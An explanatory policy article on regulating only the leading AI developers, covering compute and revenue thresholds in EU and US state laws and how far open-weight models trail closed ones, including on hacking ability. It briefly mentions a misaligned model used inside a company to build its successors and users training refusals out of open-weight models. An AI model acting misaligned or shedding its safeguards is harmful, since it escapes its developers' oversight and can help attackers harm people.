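# Regulating Only the Leading AI Developers: Fast Followers, Open-Weight Models and Foreign Competitors

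## What are leader-only AI rules, and what is the objection to them?

A leader-only AI rule places safety duties on the few companies training the most capable AI models, but not on other developers. Lawmakers identify these companies by a rough measure of scale, usually the computation used to train a model or the developer's revenue. The European Union's AI Act takes this approach for its strictest duties on general-purpose models, as do recent laws in California, New York and Illinois. In Britain, the Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", but it had passed no such law a year later.

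Critics answer that other developers soon reach the leaders' level. Some of them are too small for the rule to cover, some are in other countries, and some release their models' weights publicly. If everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer, a rule that covers only the most careful ones may achieve very little.

### How developers build and release a model

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed structure. During training, a computer runs the model on huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the output. Anyone who has the finished weights and enough hardware can run the model.

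Regulators measure the computation used to train a model in FLOP, which are arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports that one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a figure that appears in several American rules and proposals, would take about 53,000 of these chips ten weeks. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting newer chips would cost about $70 million for such a run and $7 million for one a tenth the size. These estimates assume an optimistic rental price and exclude staff and everything before the final run, so the real cost is a good deal higher.

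Once one developer has built a capable model, others can train new models on its outputs. This is called distillation, and it gives the new model some of the stronger one's ability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation among the methods that produce comparable capability with much less computation, possibly so little that the new model never crosses a legal threshold.

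A developer can keep a finished model closed, so that it runs only on servers the developer or a partner controls and customers send requests to it. Or the developer can publish the weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. The choice affects safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks such as cyberattacks. These include training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, watching for abuse and closing accounts. The developer operates all of them on a closed service. After an open-weight release, the developer's filters and account bans don't cover the copies that users run themselves, and users can try to train the refusals away.

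### Why lawmakers aim at a few firms

In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) expect new kinds of dangerous capabilities to often appear first in the most advanced general-purpose models, because of how the industry is structured. They add that the developer is better placed than its customers to respond, since only the developer can change the training data or teach the model to refuse. Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from the American company Anthropic, fits the pattern. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". Anthropic is one of the largest AI developers, the kind of company a leader-only rule would cover.

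Cost is another argument for leader-only rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten American firms at the frontier, where each system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only a few companies can carry out a frontier training run, and they do so once or twice a year. A regulator can keep up with that many runs. Caputo (2025) observes that a rule on such firms puts the burden on the big companies best able to bear it and not on users. Start-ups and university laboratories are unaffected. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that few officials understand frontier AI, and a rule covering hundreds of developers would leave those few with too much to oversee.

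How many developers a leader-only rule covers depends on how it defines the frontier. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines it by performance and includes any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best. A rule using that definition would cover a developer six months behind, along with many of the firms whose exemption critics complain about. But legislators have mostly preferred quantities that are easier to measure, such as training computation or revenue, and an efficient follower can be close to the leaders in ability while far below them on these measures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) considers training computation a weak guide to risk partly because it doesn't reflect how the developer distributes the model or who adopts it.

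### The objection, step by step

This example uses three imaginary developers. LeadCo is a large American company whose newest model took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. FollowCo is a smaller American rival that the law exempts. OpenCo works in another country and publishes its model weights.

Suppose LeadCo discovers that its new model can break into poorly defended company networks. The law requires LeadCo to test for that ability and block requests that would use it. Some months later, FollowCo offers a model that can do the same but was trained with less computation, and no law requires FollowCo to test or block anything. Then OpenCo catches up and posts its model's weights online. Extortionists whose requests were blocked by LeadCo's filters can now run OpenCo's model on rented machines, where nobody monitors how they use it.

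A company like OpenCo is plausible. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot had an open-weight model, Kimi K3, that rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to the ChinaTechNews report *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* calls Chinese laboratories the global default for open weights.

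The argument against the rule on LeadCo then runs as follows.

1. The rule binds only LeadCo and its few peers.
2. Developers outside the rule reach the same capability soon afterwards.
3. Those developers take fewer precautions.
4. So the rule either delays the harm briefly or shifts business to less careful developers.

Step 1 is true by design. Step 2 has to be measured, and the result may differ between capabilities. For example, FollowCo might match LeadCo at writing software long before it matches LeadCo at planning an intrusion. Critics more often assume step 3 than show it. FollowCo has no legal duty to test its model, but its customers may insist on tests, or it may want to protect its reputation. Step 3 is easier to defend for OpenCo, because a developer that has released its model's weights can't take some precautions.

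Even if all three premises are granted, the conclusion follows only if the delay is worth little, which depends on what other people do with it. If software makers spend the months between LeadCo's discovery and OpenCo's release repairing the flaws that LeadCo's model found, a short delay may prevent most of the damage. The claim about business holds only if customers would switch to avoid the safeguards. A law firm that uses LeadCo's model to draft contracts doesn't want to break into anyone's network, so a filter against break-ins gives it little reason to leave. It might leave because of slow releases, high prices or filters that block innocent requests.

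The argument also deals mostly with harm that users do with a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe dangers inside the developer: an employee who sabotages safety-critical systems, a foreign adversary that steals an algorithmic secret, or a misaligned model that the company uses to build its successors. LeadCo's safeguards against these dangers are just as useful when OpenCo exists. A duty to guard trade secrets could even make OpenCo take longer to catch up.

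### Futile, harmful or incomplete

People who make this argument draw three different conclusions from it, and they do not always keep them apart.

Some argue that leader-only rules have no lasting effect. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) makes the theoretical case by modelling AI training as a process with diminishing returns. In its model, each further increase in computation brings less improvement, so the advantage of very large models over modest ones shrinks, and developers with little money eventually come close to frontier ability. The paper infers that restricting total computation may not keep such ability from becoming ubiquitous. This theoretical result doesn't establish how long the leaders' advantage lasts, which is most of what a legislator would want to know. Ritchie and colleagues raise a similar concern at the national level, writing that overly strict British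 rules might deny people in Britain the benefits of AI without significantly reducing the risk worldwide. They still recommend regulating frontier developers, but with lighter rules, because a government that does nothing has few tools if things go wrong.

The charge of harm is more serious, because it implies that the world would be safer with no rule at all. If LeadCo slows down to comply, OpenCo may overtake it, and the world's most capable model would then belong to a developer the rule doesn't cover. In American politics this is usually an argument about China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that the country could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its competitive edge to China (Reuters, cited in Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*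 (Leavy, 2026), an opinion piece published the next day, responded to a call by Amodei for leading companies to go more slowly.

Amodei shares much of this fear. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) says his primary concern is that authoritarian governments will build models more powerful than American ones, whether or not they publish the weights. Yet he wants binding rules for companies like his own. He is an interested party, and rules on frontier developers would also bind his competitors. Still, his position shows that one can take foreign rivals seriously and favour regulating the leaders, provided the rules delay the leaders by less time than they can spare.

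Gavin Newsom pointed to another harm when he vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on very large models. The Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) warned that focusing on the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Newsom also thought the bill burdened some harmless uses, so he was not simply asking for wider coverage. In a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he complained that it applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

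The mildest conclusion is that the rule is incomplete. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who favour regulating large developers, raise this objection themselves. They concede that if dangerous capabilities spread widely, models well behind the frontier could help many bad actors build biological weapons, and a rule on the largest firms would not be adequate. They think it would still be necessary, because the most advanced systems would keep producing risks that nobody had yet studied. They admit to having no "very good answer" for everything behind the frontier. They doubt that restrictions on possessing powerful models would work without intensive cooperation between states, and they fear for personal liberty if governments tried. They are most confident in endorsing heavy spending to make critical infrastructure harder to attack.

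A legislature that believed the first charge, futility, could do without the rule. One that believed the second, harm, should repeal it, and one that believed the third should keep it and look for something to add. Each charge also needs different evidence. Proof that OpenCo trails LeadCo by only a few weeks would support futility, but it would not show harm unless the rule also made LeadCo lose time, customers or money that it needed to stay ahead.

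### Four kinds of duty

A rule may require LeadCo to disclose information, test its models, put safeguards on what it releases, or limit how fast it advances. Exempt developers weaken some of these rules much more than others, and much of the disagreement comes from treating all regulation as the same.

The objection is weakest against disclosure rules, which require LeadCo to publish its safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents. If LeadCo reports that its model can break into company networks, that remains true whatever OpenCo does, and the warning is more valuable because OpenCo may catch up. But nobody receives the same report from FollowCo. Disclosure rules also demand little, since a company could comply by accurately describing poor precautions. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI),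 complains that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

Testing can produce knowledge that the developer might not have sought or might have kept to itself. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that a qualified outside tester examine every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. What the tester learns about LeadCo's model is useful whether or not others catch up. The proposal would also let the government block a model that fails, but blocking LeadCo's release keeps the capability from the public only until FollowCo or OpenCo offers it.

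The same holds for safeguards on release. While only LeadCo has the capability, extortionists must get past its filters to use the only model that can help them. After OpenCo publishes its model, the filters stop only those who do not look elsewhere or who find OpenCo's model harder to use. The value of this duty in preventing misuse by determined people therefore depends almost entirely on the lag. The lag matters less when the danger is that LeadCo's own model will behave badly while serving ordinary customers, because those customers are using LeadCo's model however safe or unsafe OpenCo's is.

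The objection applies most strongly to limits on speed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve their own successors, along with a slower pace at the frontier generally. FollowCo and OpenCo can narrow the gap each month that LeadCo waits, unless they have been advancing by copying LeadCo, in which case they may slow down too. Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to develop more advanced AI first.

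Heim and Koessler recommend that, other things being equal, stricter requirements should have a higher threshold, so that they cover fewer developers. This is fair to small developers and saves regulators a great deal of work. But it also means that release safeguards and speed limits, the duties whose effects exempt developers can most easily undo, will tend to bind the fewest firms.

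## Which developers do current rules cover, and which do they miss?

The European Union's compute threshold is a tenth of the one in California, New York and Illinois, and it triggers heavier duties. The state laws also have a revenue test, and most of their duties apply only to developers that meet both tests. The US federal government has relied on a voluntary programme, a voluntary accord and, in June 2026, an export-control order.

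### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts general-purpose models into two tiers. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks they find. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect their models against theft and tampering.

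A model falls into the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is less capable than the computation suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using evidence such as benchmark results and the number of business users. It could therefore apply the upper-tier rules to an efficient follower without new legislation, but it would first have to identify the model and justify the designation.

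Providers that publish their weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties only for models in the lower tier. Providers of open-weight models with systemic risk have the same duties as providers of closed ones. Coverage depends on the model's capability and whether the provider offers it on the EU market, not on the provider's revenue.

### Three state laws with one template

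New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, share most of their wording with California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. All three define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company that trains one is a "frontier developer", and is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

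SB 53 has applied since January 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) gives January 1, 2027 as the date New York's law takes effect. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the same date for Illinois, but the text of the Illinois law delays two of the largest duties, the safety framework and the audit, until 2028.

| | Compute above 10^26 FLOP | Compute above 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million |
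|---|---|---|
| Report at each release | Contact details, release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions | Also summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and of outside evaluators' part in them |
| Safety framework | None | Write, publish and follow one; review it every year |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York, Illinois) | Same |
| Models used inside the company | None | Send the state regular summaries of risk assessments |
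| Public statements | Nothing misleading about catastrophic risk | Also nothing misleading about compliance with the framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation (California, Illinois) | Also an anonymous internal channel (California, Illinois) |
| Registration with the state | None | New York and Illinois |
| Independent audit | None | Illinois, every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine for breaking these duties | None | $1 million per violation; $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois |

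A frontier developer with little revenue can meet the release duty with a page of ordinary product information that doesn't have to mention danger. If it publishes nothing, the state can't fine it, because the main penalty sections in all three laws apply only to large frontier developers. In California, however, an employee who suffers retaliation for whistleblowing can sue the company, whatever its revenue.

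Large developers have more obligations, but they set much of the standard themselves. Each company's safety framework must describe how it identifies dangerous capabilities, applies mitigations, decides on release and secures unreleased weights. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, which gives the company a reason to keep its commitments vague. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois audit the most significant difference between the three laws. The audit has a similar limit, because the auditor checks only whether the company did what the law and its framework require. The auditor does get access to unredacted documents and cannot have a financial interest in the developer.

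These laws define a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They exclude information that people can already get in similar form, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model". So LeadCo, the large American developer in the earlier example, can't leave a risk out of its assessment on the grounds that OpenCo's downloadable model gives the same instructions.

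None of the three laws exempts open-weight models. They define "deploy" as making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which covers posting the weights online. An open-weight developer above both thresholds must produce the same framework and reports as a closed one. But the deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it, and the developer may never discover it if the model was running on someone else's machine.

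The California Legislature knowingly left followers out of SB 53. In its findings, it gave the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" and acknowledged that these companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but the threshold stays at 10^26 until the legislature changes it.

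### What New York removed

New York's governor first signed a broader version of the RAISE Act. That version also counted a smaller model made by distillation as a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million, according to a summary on JD Supra, a site that carries law firms' commentary. It defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on computation for frontier models. The amendment replaced this spending test with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The amended text also omits the distillation clause.

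The deleted spending test would have covered a rich laboratory that sells nothing, which the revenue test does not. The deleted distillation clause would have had less effect than it seems, because a follower that distilled a strong model for $6 million would legally have had a frontier model but would not have been a large developer until its total spending passed $100 million.

### Federal arrangements in 2026

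The federal programme instead selects models by how well they can carry out cyberattacks. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed agencies to build a classified benchmark of this ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Those partners, including operators of critical infrastructure, would then have a head start on the general public in strengthening their defences.

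Because this test measures ability, it could cover a cheap but capable model that the state laws would miss. But it measures only one kind of ability, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens and mediocre at hacking would not be a covered model. Taking part is also optional, and the order expressly creates no licensing or preclearance requirement.

The order doesn't mention open weights. Its definition of a covered model doesn't depend on how the developer plans to release it, so an open-weight developer could take part by giving the government access to its model before publishing the weights. Taking part would mean withholding the weights while trusted partners used the model, and the order doesn't require the developer to do that. The finished framework might include more on this, but The Information reported that in early November the administration was refusing to release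 information about it.

On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department went further and used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. An October 2026 Lawfare article on the many open questions about the arrangement describes it as a de facto licensing system. The government can therefore stop a leading developer's release without a frontier AI statute, at least for a few weeks. This worked because Anthropic's models are closed and the company could switch off access, which a developer cannot do for weights it has already posted.

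The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia were at the White House meeting, and that the administration is considering whether to make the terms binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is the narrowest of the arrangements because it covers only the companies that signed it and has no threshold that a follower could cross.

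### Five developers under four laws

Whether a law covers a developer often depends on a number that the developer may not publish. Outsiders commonly estimate it as

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Tokens are the word fragments a model processes, and its active parameters are those it uses for each token. Each active parameter is used in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training program calculates how to adjust that parameter.

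Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2, the 2025 predecessor of Kimi K3, gives about 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens. The estimate is then

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP,

or under a third of the European threshold and 3 per cent of the American one. The formula omits later training, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and the training program rewards success. Ball and Ramakrishnan put such work at 10 to 20 per cent of a frontier model's training computation in mid-2025, with many observers expecting more. Adding a fifth of the total for it would bring Kimi K2 to about 3.7 × 10^24, still below both thresholds.

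Kimi K3 came out a year later. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites a trend of four- to fivefold annual growth in the computation used to train frontier models. If Moonshot kept to that trend, Kimi K3 took about 1.2 to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. This estimate is not based on Kimi K3's own specifications, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of three. A third of the estimate would put Kimi K3 below the European threshold, while three times the estimate would still be less than half the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. To reach the American threshold, Moonshot would have had to multiply both the active parameters and the training tokens of Kimi K2 by almost six.

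The table uses that estimate for Kimi K3. It assumes that the leading laboratory and the low-revenue laboratory each used more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model, and that every developer offers its model in the jurisdiction concerned. Ergo is an open-weight model from Amazon.

| Developer | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US laboratory, closed model | All systemic-risk duties | All duties | All duties, with registration | All duties; framework and audit from 2028 |
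| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | Probably all systemic-risk duties; no open-source exemption | Probably none | Probably none | Probably none |
| Amazon, Ergo | All systemic-risk duties above 10^25 FLOP; light duties below | All duties if Ergo took over 10^26 FLOP; otherwise none for Ergo | Same test as California | Same test as California |
| Small US firm that modifies Kimi K3 | None unless the modification is very large | None | None | Probably none |
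| Well-funded laboratory with little revenue | All systemic-risk duties | Basic release report, incidents, honesty, whistleblowers; no fines | Basic release report, incidents, honesty; no fines | As California, with a 72-hour deadline |

The state laws don't cover Moonshot because of their compute threshold, not because the company is Chinese. New York's law applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, so it could cover a Chinese model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, though enforcing it in Beijing may be difficult. Kimi K3 reportedly rivalled the leading American models. If the estimate of its training compute is roughly right, a model can compete at the frontier with a small fraction of the compute that American states use to define a frontier model.

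Amazon's revenue is far above the threshold, so its duties for Ergo depend on how Amazon trained it. If Amazon also had a larger, closed model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, it would be a large frontier developer, but its framework would have to cover only its frontier models. The framework would not have to cover an Ergo trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, even though anyone could download Ergo's weights.

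Almost none of the rules cover the small firm. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For Kimi K3 that would be 4 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the whole training of Kimi K2. Training away the model's refusals would take far less. In New York, companies that only use, host, license or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Modifying the weights is not on that list, but the law would still cover the small firm only if it used more than 10^26 FLOP itself.

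Illinois defines a frontier developer differently from California and New York, where it is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computation to pass the threshold. If OpenCo trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes it, and FollowCo improves it with another 2 × 10^25, the result is a frontier model because it took 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in all. But on the most natural reading of the California and New York definitions, it has no frontier developer, because neither company passed the threshold alone. The Illinois definition covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" in the definition of such a model, which counts the original training too, so a regulator could argue that FollowCo is covered. By the same argument, a two-person firm that briefly fine-tuned a very large open-weight model would be a frontier developer,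 which legislators are unlikely to have wanted.

The European and American approaches differ most in how they treat laboratories with low revenue. The EU would require such a laboratory to test its model and reduce the risks, and could fine it for failing to do so. The three states would require little more than a product page and incident reports. A laboratory financed by many separate investors could use this gap, but one controlled by a large company could not, because the laws add together the revenue of companies under common control.

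### Why training compute is an imperfect trigger

Lowering the 10^26 threshold would close some of these gaps. Others would remain at any threshold, because regulators care about what the resulting model can do, and training compute only measures how much computation was used to train it.

Efficient training and distillation can keep a capable follower under a threshold. So can starting from a published model, because most of these laws count only what the company adds, not the work that went into the original model.

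The computation a model uses when it answers weakens the link further. Many recent models work through a problem at length before answering, and they often do better with more time. In Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example, OpenAI released o1, its first model of this type, in September 2024 alongside a much smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller model could outperform many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet it almost certainly fell below 10^26 FLOP. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in both subjects. None of these laws counts the computation a customer buys when a model answers, so two customers could get quite different abilities from the same model without any change in its legal status.

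Even the computation that the laws count is hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include computation used to generate artificial training data, or a failed run that the developer had to restart. They also ask what should happen if a developer uses a regulated model to find a more efficient design, then trains a successor below the threshold. A regulator could settle these questions, but three states might each settle them differently, and a company near the threshold would have reason to prefer the counting method that exempted it.

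Compute still has practical advantages. A developer can estimate it before training starts, but can't know then what the model will be able to do. When California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they will be covered and whether outsiders can verify it. Training compute meets the first criterion well and the second tolerably, at least when the developer publishes the model's parameter count and number of training tokens. A capability test would fit the law's purpose better, but developers would learn whether they were covered only after spending most of the money.

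### How many models will cross the thresholds

As chips get cheaper and budgets grow, more developers pass any fixed threshold, so a rule written for a few leaders gradually comes to cover the whole industry.

Kumar and Manning forecast how quickly this will happen. They first project that the total computation used for AI will grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year. That figure is a weighted average of 3.4, from a detailed industry analysis, and 6.3, from the historical record, with three times as much weight on the lower one. They then assign 40 per cent of the total in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in the two years after, to training publicly released models. Finally, they divide that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the biggest accounted for about 90 per cent of training computation.

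| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 by the end of 2028 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 by the end of 2028 | 45–148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run to date | – | 14–16 new models a year | 6–35 a year |

Kumar and Manning forecast a fortyfold increase in the number of models above 10^26 FLOP in under four years, but the forecast depends heavily on how concentrated the industry will be. They assume that the largest run uses between 5 and 50 per cent of a year's training computation. At 50 per cent, only two runs of that size are possible in a year, while at 5 per cent 20 are. The median forecasts are also closer to a lower bound, especially for models far behind the leaders, because the database behind them lists only notable models.

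The forecast starts from the April 2025 counts, so they can't test it. Illinois will provide a partial check, because it must publish a list of the large frontier developers that register from January 2027. That list will count companies with over $500 million in revenue rather than models. One company may have several models above the threshold, so 81 models would not mean 81 regulated developers. Kumar and Manning also caution that their totals include models offered only in other countries, which European and American rules might not reach, and leave out modified versions that the rules might cover.

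A relative threshold, such as a tenth of the computation used in the largest training run so far, would keep regulators' caseload steady, but it has a serious drawback for regulating followers. If the largest run grows four- to fivefold a year, a record-setting model will fall below the threshold after about a year and a half. The model will be as dangerous as before, and more developers will be able to build one like it. A fixed threshold eventually covers followers that use enough computation, but legislators lose that benefit if they raise the threshold to keep up with the leaders.

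### Triggers based on the company

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest basing coverage on the company instead of the model. A law might apply to any developer whose yearly spending on AI research or computation passes a set amount. They argue that American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies because their products are risky and change quickly. Under a spending test, a company that spends billions on AI would remain covered if it switched to small models that use more computation to answer each question. It would have no reason to keep a model's training just under a legal limit, and its regulator wouldn't need to decide whether a failed training run counts toward that limit.

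The revenue test in the state laws goes some way towards the spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose. But a developer owes the main duties only if it passes both the revenue test and the compute test, so the laws probably miss Moonshot because of its compute and the low-revenue laboratory because of its revenue. Revenue is also a poor substitute for spending, because a laboratory can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it has sold anything. New York's original test, which was based on spending, was closer to what Ball and Ramakrishnan propose.

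A spending test can also miss new entrants. Large developers can't easily avoid a company trigger, but an efficient follower may spend too little to reach it. If FollowCo matches last year's best model for a twentieth of the cost, its accounts will look like those of dozens of harmless start-ups. Lowering the limit enough to cover FollowCo would also cover those start-ups, creating the large group of regulated firms that Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to avoid.

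The laws also take effect late for fast-growing developers because they use the previous year's revenue. Suppose FollowCo earned almost nothing in 2026, then releases a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in February 2027 and earns $600 million from it by December. Under all three state laws, it remains an ordinary frontier developer throughout 2027 and becomes a large one on January 1, 2028. Its Illinois audit duty begins at the end of March 2028, about 13 months after the release.

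## How far behind the leaders are the followers?

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about three to eight months on most measures from 2026. For hacking ability, the gap is four to seven months. The estimates vary because researchers test different abilities and count from different dates, and because the leading developers keep some of their strongest models private.

### Counting back from a score

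Researchers can measure a lag by taking the follower's score on a test and finding the date when a leader first scored that high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, on November 4, 2026. The model scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

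A follower's lag is shortest on the day it releases a model, then grows by a day each day until it releases a better one. An average over several months includes this waiting time, but a figure for release day does not.

The measured lag also depends on which leading model the researcher decides the follower has matched. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Its lag is more than eight months if counted from GPT-5, the model it had overtaken, and five months if counted from Gemini 3 Pro, whose release took the leaders past Kimi K2.6's level.

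### General capability

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged behind closed models by three months on average since January 2023. In May 2026, it repeated the estimate for the first five months of that year and got four months. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and counted back to the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better.

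The estimated lag depends heavily on the definition of "significantly". Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It treated a follower as level with a leader if the follower scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. This is generous to followers, because a model that is probably weaker can count as having caught up. When Epoch required the follower's best-estimate score to be higher than the leader's, the average lag rose to six months.

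The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. CAISI tested it on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and it did about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

CAISI combined the benchmarks with a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is

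p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescales ability so that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out in the same week, scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

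Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported a shorter lag for a model from another Chinese company. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it in June, and its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

### Cyber capability

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. Its first public estimate of how far open-weight models lag, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), gives a range of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

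AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The easiest were suited to a technically minded beginner, while the eight hardest usually need a specialist with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier.

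The second kind was the cyber range, a simulated company network that the model has to take over step by step without human help. Here GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best at hacking even when new. AISI's upper figure of seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 but understates how far behind DeepSeek is. AISI puts less weight on the ranges because it has only a few. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track during a long task.

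CAISI's tests gave a similar result for GLM-5.2, which had similar cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. It was six months behind overall, so an open-weight model can be closer to the leaders at hacking than it is in general.

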